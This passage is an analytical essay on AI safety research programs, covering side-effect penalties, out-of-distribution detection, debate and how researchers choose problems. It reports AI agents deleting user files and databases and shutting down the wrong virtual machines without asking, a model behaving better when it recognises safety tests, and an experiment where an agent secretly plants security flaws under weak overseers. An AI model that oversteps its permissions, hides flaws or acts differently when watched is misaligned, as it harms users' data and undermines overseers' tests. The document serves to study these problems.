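The sum runs over all N possible situations x. In the simplest case, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of situations that the action has made unreachable.

Suppose a box blocks a robot's path, and there are 20 possible arrangements of robot and box. Pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, rules out 15 of them, so d = 0.75. Pushing it aside rules out only 2, so d = 0.1. The corner route saves a step worth 1 point, but if β is 2, its penalty is 2 × (0.75 − 0.1) = 1.3 points higher, so the robot takes the longer route. An older penalty depended only on whether the robot could restore the exact situation s′. Neither push allows that, so both would receive the same penalty and the robot would take the corner route.

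The choice of comparison matters as much as the formula. In one test world, a person is about to eat a sushi dish on a conveyor belt. Eating it is irreversible, so if the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, the agent moves the dish off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls off and breaks. If the penalty instead compares the current state with a world in which the agent never acted, and the vase therefore broke, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing the agent's last action with doing nothing for one step, and looking ahead for delayed effects.

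Their experiments used small grids where a computer could consider every possible situation, which is impossible for a real office. A related method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the situations with a set of goals and penalizes any change in how well the agent could pursue them. Alexander Turner, who developed it, later got it working in larger and more chaotic simulated worlds. But in the 2022 essay *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner called the method "pointless for AGI [artificial general intelligence] alignment". Another researcher who had left the topic replied that such penalties were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion.

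Four years later, the damage was to people's files rather than vases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that the model deleted user files and entire business databases without consent. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI said files had disappeared in a handful of cases when users ran the model with full access and no sandbox, the isolated environment that normally limits what it can change. In one case, the model wiped a user's whole home directory while trying to change a setting for a temporary directory. In another, during internal use at OpenAI, a user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

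These failures have a different cause from the robot's. The robot breaks the vase because its reward doesn't account for vases, but a language model has learned from its training text that people want to keep their files. In the first failure, the model mispredicted what a command would do, and a penalty can't deter an agent from an effect it doesn't predict. A penalty might have helped in the second.

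OpenAI has relied on more specific remedies. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training that rewarded the model for not undoing edits a simulated user made to files while it was working. This training targets one kind of side effect, whereas the general penalty was supposed to make such specific training unnecessary. OpenAI nevertheless found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

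Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tried a more general approach. They labeled each of an agent's tools by its effect, from harmless calculation to irreversible actions such as deleting a calendar event or sending an email. The agent has to ask before doing anything irreversible, and a program can check whether it did. They cite the earlier work on side effects but took the labels from compiler research of the 1980s. Small models learned to ask before using familiar tools, but the training carried over only partly to new ones. They also cite a test of office agents that found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs.

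Attainable utility preservation does have one descendant for language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the shape of the formula but replaced the goals with the opinions of weaker models. Each of these overseers scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The system picks the action with the highest value of

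U − λ × penalty,

where U is how strongly the main agent favors the action. After a bad outcome λ rises, and after a good one it falls slightly, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. In a text adventure game with a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

The results on 300 programming tasks are less impressive. The agent wrote several solutions to each task, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The table compares the results of three ways of choosing a solution.

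| How the system chose | Solutions with a hidden flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty, with a target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the least thorough solution | 0% | 12.0% |

A rule that ignored the overseers would have done almost as well. Picking the thorough solution at random 9% of the time, and the least thorough one otherwise, would let through about 5% flawed solutions and solve about 13.5% of the tasks. The overseers' judgment therefore added less than one percentage point. The method also requires feedback after each choice on whether the outcome was bad, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge is often unrealistic.

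So side effects became a real problem, and people mostly dealt with them using sandboxes, permissions and specific training. Research on the early penalties produced a careful catalog of the ways they fail, which would save time for anyone who tries them again.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to either keep performing well in new surroundings or detect that it wasn't. Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones.

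A few months later, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple detector based on a classifier's confidence in its top label. A classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the possible labels. If the top label gets 97%, the image is probably of a familiar kind, and if it gets only 40%, the system can ask a person to look. Many papers then offered more elaborate detectors. Researchers usually trained a classifier on one collection of pictures, then tested whether the detector could pick out pictures mixed in from another. A common score is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

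Later tests undermined much of the apparent progress. One approach was to train a model to estimate how probable a picture is, then flag the improbable ones. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models, trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. In 2021 Fahim Tajwar and colleagues compared several leading detectors, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's original, on 16 pairs of datasets and found that none was consistently better than the others.

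Some of the test sets were also wrong. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in 2023 that in some collections of supposedly unfamiliar pictures, more than half contained objects from categories the classifier had learned. If half the pictures in a collection do, a perfect detector that treats them as familiar scores only about 75%. A detector that scores higher must be using something else, such as a difference in style between that collection and the familiar pictures.

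Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs seems to have been held back more by bad measurement than by bad timing, though it was also hard to define "unfamiliar." Defining it is even harder for a language model trained on much of the internet. The underlying danger, a gap between test conditions and real use, remains. Anthropic faced it when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized its safety tests and behaved better in them, and a detector for strange photographs would not have helped. The research produced better test sets and a baseline that takes little compute, but nobody seems to have documented one of these detectors preventing an accident.

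### Has debate worked?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good judgments take too much effort to make often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested letting a system see its true reward only occasionally and learn signs of it that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. RLHF put a version of this into practice within a year.

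In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge who couldn't answer the question alone. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. No language model at the time could argue well enough to test this, so they used handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, chosen in turn by two debaters who could see the whole image. The debaters' choices raised its accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%.

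By 2024, language models could hold real arguments. Akbir Khan and colleagues had them debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% with debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

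The mixed results matter more for safety. A future system might be hard to supervise because it understands things its judge doesn't, and showing the judge a quotation won't always fix that. A dishonest debater could also build an argument so long that nobody can find the error in it. Overman and Bayati cite theoretical work from 2025 on when debate can still work despite such arguments.

Debate is still the best example on the list of a method that was too early. The main idea hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, and it began to work on realistic questions once models improved. Researchers still use the method from the 2018 paper in experiments, though there is little public evidence that debate has made a released model safer.

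### Safe exploration and real accidents

A system that learns by trial and error may try something disastrous. Amodei and colleagues called this arguably the most studied of their five problems. Engineers could already program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it got too close to the ground, but this approach works only for dangers they can foresee. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which robots had to reach goals while keeping collisions and other damage below a limit.

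"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated safe exploration by asking whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. AI companies have mostly taken the second approach. A language model learns about the world from text before it takes any action, so it can learn what deleting a database does without deleting one. Companies trained models on text because it made them more capable, and it would be hard to trace that choice to research on safe exploration. Agents can still do damage while they practice or work, and the usual protection is again a sandbox. OpenAI, for example, runs its cloud coding agent in an isolated container with no network access by default.

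*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real failures. Under safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how drivers behaved but rarely did, and investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the car couldn't tell a white truck from the sky, and the driver had relied too much on the automation.

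Both cars' technical failures were closer to distribution shift, since each system met a scene it couldn't interpret and neither car was experimenting in the sense the 2016 paper meant. But Raji and Dobbe are right that a better learning method would have fixed only part of the problem, because both companies expected their software to fail sometimes and relied on a person who wasn't ready to take over.

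Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer center spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles. Regulators approved an important new cancer drug on evidence from 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, too few for Watson to change its lung cancer advice. When the center ended the project, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. The more easily obtained substitute for expert judgment had failed, much as the 2016 paper warned, but privacy law and a poor choice of task were among the reasons.

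### The people who stayed

Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Schulman and Steinhardt, five of the six people who wrote the 2016 list, later shaped the research programs it covered. The list did not cause their interest in safety, because they were already interested when they wrote it.

Turner's career is better evidence that an unsuccessful program can train useful people. Turner gave up on side-effect penalties and in 2023 helped popularize steering vectors for language models. Two years later, Anthropic used one to check Sonnet 4.5's test results.

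## How should researchers choose what to work on?

Schulman writes in *How to do research*, a guide for people in machine learning, that choosing the right problem matters even more than technical skill. Researchers call this judgment taste. It develops slowly because a researcher may need years to find out that a project was a bad idea.

The published advice conflicts. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants researchers to start from the real goal and measure progress on a proxy task. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability research who now works on AI policy, wants them to start from a catastrophe and work out which step toward it their research would prevent. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks this sort of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries.

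None of these rules would have worked well for all five programs. Reasoning backward from a catastrophe would have helped most with robustness, and proxy tasks would have helped most with saliency maps.

### Pick a test that could change your mind

Nanda and colleagues illustrate their method with models that behave better when they recognize a test. The goal is to stop future models from doing this. Those models don't exist yet, so researchers need a proxy task, such as removing the behavior from a current model that shows it. Before they start, they should ask whether success would convince them that they had come closer to the goal, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

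Next they should try the easy methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a simple probe. They should invent a new method only if these fail.

A proxy task can be a benchmark or a testable prediction. Someone who claims to understand part of a network can predict what will happen when that part changes, and anyone with access to the model can check the prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply.

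The method also lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task for a fixed period, which the DeepMind team tries to keep to two weeks. They then look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real. If they can't think of one, they may extend the period once before moving on. Nanda explained the time limit in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by saying that most of the things a researcher could try will lead nowhere, so it helps to fail fast.

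Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely. Its members follow their curiosity until they think they know what is going on, and use an objective task mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues think the team is unusually successful at this, but they don't expect the approach to suit many of their readers. They are probably right, though this means the rule is less necessary for researchers with better taste.

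The usual objection to proxy tasks is that a method can score well on them without achieving the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every serious deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could mislead them, but they offer no general method for noticing when it has.

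A proxy can also stop working as models improve. A current model can be made to reveal a secret by writing the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A reader of the announcement pointed out that this may work only because current models don't resist it. A researcher who tested it today might conclude that nobody needs to look inside the network, even though that may be false for the next generation of models.

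Yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but the new rule requires them to beat methods that skip this work. The projects that survive will be the ones that improve a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Testing predictions partly addresses this objection because it measures understanding. But a team that has to show results within weeks will still be tempted to work on improving a metric instead.

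In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), who works at OpenAI, agrees that researchers need feedback but wants it to come from strict tests of the explanations themselves. One such test replaces real activity in the model with activity predicted from the explanation, as the Goodfire team did with neurons. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

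Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it trains special models from scratch to do this. Researchers can use tests like these to show that an explanation is correct, but not that anybody needs it.

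### Reason backward from the catastrophe

Segerie came to his rule after someone at his talk in Paris on AI risks and interpretability asked what the point of the research was. He had no answer that convinced him. For months he had been telling people that they could work on interpretability, but he had not asked what chain of events would lead to a disaster and whether the work would prevent any step in it. When he did ask, he couldn't connect his own work to the threat, and he moved to policy.

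For circuits research, the chain of events might begin with a model that learns to deceive its developers. It passes their tests, the company releases it, and it does something terrible once it has enough access. An interpretability tool could break the chain at the testing stage, but only if it detects the deception, the company uses it on that model, and managers act on the result. If the chances of these were 50%, 60% and 50%, the tool would prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15% of such disasters. Nobody knows the real figures, but a researcher who writes out the steps can see that a better detector won't help if managers ignore its results.

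People who do this exercise can still disagree. A reader told Segerie that distinguishing honest models from deceptive ones is the link that interpretability would break. The reader cited Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which found internal activity associated with concealment in episodes where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

The chain can also change. Segerie once argued publicly that outside evaluations of AI models might do more harm than good, because they had never blocked a release and companies could use them to look responsible. Two years later, his own organization was running evaluations for the European Union's AI Act, which had given such evaluations legal force, at least on paper. He now wishes more people would regularly set aside time to try to demolish their own plans.

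### Follow the deep question

Ngo made his objection in a comment on the announcement by Nanda and colleagues. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance what good the most important breakthroughs will do. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. He argued that researchers who must justify everything by its impact will avoid questions like theirs, and that a younger generation may give up on fundamental progress without knowing what it is giving up.

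David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, made a similar case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). The essay tells how Galileo showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away through his telescope. They saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look.

A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle. He had been thinking for years about the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and added that background to the essay. With this correction, Galileo is a better model for researchers. He had no application in mind, but he did have a question that the instrument could help to answer. (He also owed the instrument to spectacle makers, who had been improving lenses for their customers.)

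Rohin Shah replied to Ngo in the same thread that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks small steps can reduce the risk should lean toward taking them. Ngo then said he had confused two complaints in his wording, one about work meant mainly to persuade politicians and company leaders, and another about engineering without science. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence.

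Shah and Ngo could both be right, because most advances may be small while the few large ones matter more in total. To decide whose view to follow, a researcher would need to know how often ambitious projects succeed and how much the successes are worth. Neither had such figures. Famous examples can't provide them, because histories leave out the people who followed a deep question and found nothing.

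Another reader replied that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, for example, Potts credits interpretability with a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and, later, with better designs for language and vision models. These are real benefits, but most of them made models more capable. A safety researcher who counts on unforeseen payoffs has to consider that they may serve someone else's goal.

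Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and think that some of the field should do it. Their argument is about what the next person to join the field should work on. Researchers enjoy curiosity-driven science, so it probably attracts too many people. The 2025 survey counted two or three times as many people in reverse engineering as in pragmatic interpretability, which supports their argument but can't show what the right balance is.

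### What each rule would have recommended

A fair test uses only what people knew when each program began. The table shows the advice a sensible person following each rule would probably have given.

| Program | Choose a proxy task | Reason backward from harm | Follow a deep question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded robustness (2013, with security claims from 2017) | Go ahead, and measure robust accuracy | Study spammers and pirates instead | Go ahead, because nobody can explain the errors |
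| Certified defenses (2017) | Go ahead, because a weak attack can't inflate a proof | Prove things about aircraft controllers, not photographs | Go ahead, for the theorems |
| Saliency maps and feature visualization (2013) | Plant a flaw and see whether people find it | Check whether a map stops someone from trusting a wrong answer | Go ahead, because the pictures are intriguing |
| RLHF (2017) | Go ahead, and test it where the true score is known but hidden | Go ahead, because badly written goals are a likely cause of disaster | Probably choose something else |
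| Circuits (2020) | Wait for better models, or use planted flaws | Go ahead, if a complete account seems possible | Go ahead |

The proxy-task rule fails for robustness because it relies on the researcher's own beliefs. In 2014 a reasonable person could have thought that a classifier that resisted every tiny change would be much harder for criminals to fool. Success would have changed that person's mind, so robust accuracy would have passed as a proxy, and the work could have continued for ten years.

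Doubting the proxy wasn't enough either. Even Carlini, a leading expert who distrusted the standard measure of attacks, had trouble replacing it. His *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024) contains his private notes from those years, with comments on how each idea turned out. One of the earliest entries lists other ways to measure an attack, such as allowing changes only to unimportant parts of the picture. In a later entry he still disliked norm-bounded attacks, but the best alternative he could think of was to confine the changes to a small box. He also planned a talk telling researchers to stop the norm-bounded "nonsense", but never gave it. In 2024 he still considered the question of how to measure attacks properly mostly open.

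Reasoning backward does much better here. Spammers had been misspelling words to get past filters for years, so a researcher in 2013 could already name real attackers and see that they didn't limit themselves to invisible changes. The drawback of this advice is that fewer people would have worked on the simplified problem, where researchers learned to test defenses properly. That drawback may be small, because spammers adapt too, and anyone fighting them would have had to learn the same lesson.

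For certified defenses, the same reasoning favors work on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Engineers already knew some things such a network must never do, and the range of possible inputs came from physics rather than an assumption about attackers. Someone choosing proxy tasks might have preferred proofs about photographs because certified accuracy is such a trustworthy score, and a curious mathematician might have preferred them too. In *Two rules for good research taste*, agarriga warns researchers not to choose a method because its equations are attractive, and the formula for the radius in randomized smoothing is very attractive.

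For saliency maps, both planning rules lead to nearly the same experiment, in which people use the maps to look for a mistake that the researcher already knows about. Researchers could have run it in 2013, at least on a small scale, and it would have revealed most of the problems that took five or more years to come out. Curiosity alone would not have revealed them, because a picture of a bird's outline satisfies the wish to see what a network is using, even if the network isn't using the bird. Researchers guided by curiosity therefore need to ask a question whose answer could be no.

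RLHF is evidence against Ngo's view. Its inventors said in advance what it was for, and within five years it did much of that. Someone looking for deep truths about intelligence would have had little reason to collect human judgments of simulated backflips. Ngo might answer that RLHF is not the kind of breakthrough he meant, and he says he is unsure whether it has done more good than harm. A theory of impact can also be right about the next few years and badly wrong about what follows, as Christiano's was when debate and amplification turned out to need far better models.

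Reasoning backward also has trouble with RLHF, because people usually ask only which link their work would break. In 2017, someone could have drawn the second chain that Habryka later described, from better products to faster AI development. The start of this chain was visible because the inventors had been open about their commercial hopes for the method, though nobody could have estimated how large the effect would be. Anyone who uses Segerie's rule should also look for links that their work would strengthen.

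Research on circuits is the hardest case. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, Nanda and colleagues usually recommend waiting until models improve. In 2020 language models didn't yet scheme or recognize when they were being tested, so a researcher following this advice would have worked on something else. But some of the people who kept working on circuits learned skills that proved useful once there was something worth investigating. Reasoning backward from the value of a complete account of a network would have supported the program, but that is a poor reason because it ignores whether anybody can produce one.

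Curiosity is the best guide to choosing work on circuits, but it doesn't help a researcher decide when to stop. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues for continuing because ambitious interpretability could produce guarantees about a model's honesty, while pragmatic interpretability offers nothing so decisive. A potential benefit that large can justify continuing after almost any number of failures, so this argument doesn't provide a stopping point either.

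### How far to trust this comparison

Five programs are too few to rank three rules. A rule no better than a coin flip would still be right about at least four of the five programs 19% of the time. With three such rules, the chance that at least one does that well is 46%.

The five cases aren't independent. Certified defenses grew out of the robustness program, and Chris Olah worked on both feature visualization and circuits. All five also became large enough for people to write about. If following one of the rules tends to make researchers drop good ideas at the start, those ideas are missing from the table, and the rule looks better than it is.

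Hindsight is harder to correct for. Someone reasoning backward in 2013 might have imagined doctored stop signs, as many researchers did. We can easily say now that this person would have studied spammers, because we know how the robustness program turned out.

Carlini's notes are useful because he wrote them before he knew the results. In 2017 he considered writing a paper about backdoors but decided it probably wouldn't be interesting. Other researchers published a well-known paper on backdoors later that year. He also had an early idea for attacks that corrupt a network's training data, but missed the chance to be first. He says he fairly often passed over ideas because he thought they wouldn't matter, and they later became important.

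He also misjudged difficulty. One entry sketches a way to prove that a network is robust by using a limit on its sensitivity. He reported that nothing he tried made this work. Other researchers later built such limits into the network itself, and by 2026 this approach had produced some of the best certified results. An expert's failure with a method is weak evidence that the method is hopeless, particularly if the expert was applying it to ordinary networks.

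### Checks for the first few months

Researchers don't have to settle which rule is best before they start. Checks that take days or weeks would have revealed many of the mistakes that wasted a lot of resources in these programs.

1. Name the attacker or the failure. Write down who or what causes the harm, what they are able to do, and what they would do next if the method worked. A few minutes' thought is enough to see that a vandal can simply knock the stop sign over. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers pass the check, because their attackers are real and may type anything. Where there is no attacker, a specific accident will do, such as a network that tells a pilot to fly straight on toward another aircraft.

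2. Run a test that the method could fail. Guided backpropagation would have failed in 2014 if anyone had scrambled the network's weights. Researchers still skip such tests. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defense accepted by a leading security conference although the paper's own figures showed that its inventors had tested it wrongly. Their code had a bug, and when Carlini changed one line, the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. It is best to choose the test before building the method, when nobody has a stake in the result yet.

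3. Compare the method with the simplest alternative. Ten participants were enough to show that ordinary photographs explained neurons better than feature visualizations did. DeepMind's researchers could have compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes at the start of 2024 and saved themselves months. The comparison has to match the purpose, though, since sparse autoencoders did better at open-ended discovery. The details of the comparison also matter. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper called AxBench, which found that simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do, and a response arguing that sparse autoencoders can win after all.

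4. Write down what result would end the project, and when. Redwood's adviser thought that its worst mistake with the injury classifier was taking too long to notice that the approach wasn't working. A date helps only if somebody enforces it, and Nanda and colleagues suggest discussing the results with a person outside the project when the time is up.

Anyone who applied the last check to debate and set a deadline in 2018 would have given up long before language models could argue well enough to try it. So the note should also include what would justify starting again, which for debate was a model that could hold a real argument. Carlini keeps his old ideas in a single file and rereads the recent entries whenever he finishes a project, because new techniques can quickly turn a bad idea into a good one.

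A deadline of a few months is also too short for a program like Gao's, in which every method scores zero on the strictest test and may continue to for years. A researcher there could set a target on a weaker test, such as explaining a behavior with half as many parts and no loss of accuracy. Missing that target would be a good reason to try a different method, though it wouldn't prove that networks are impossible to understand.
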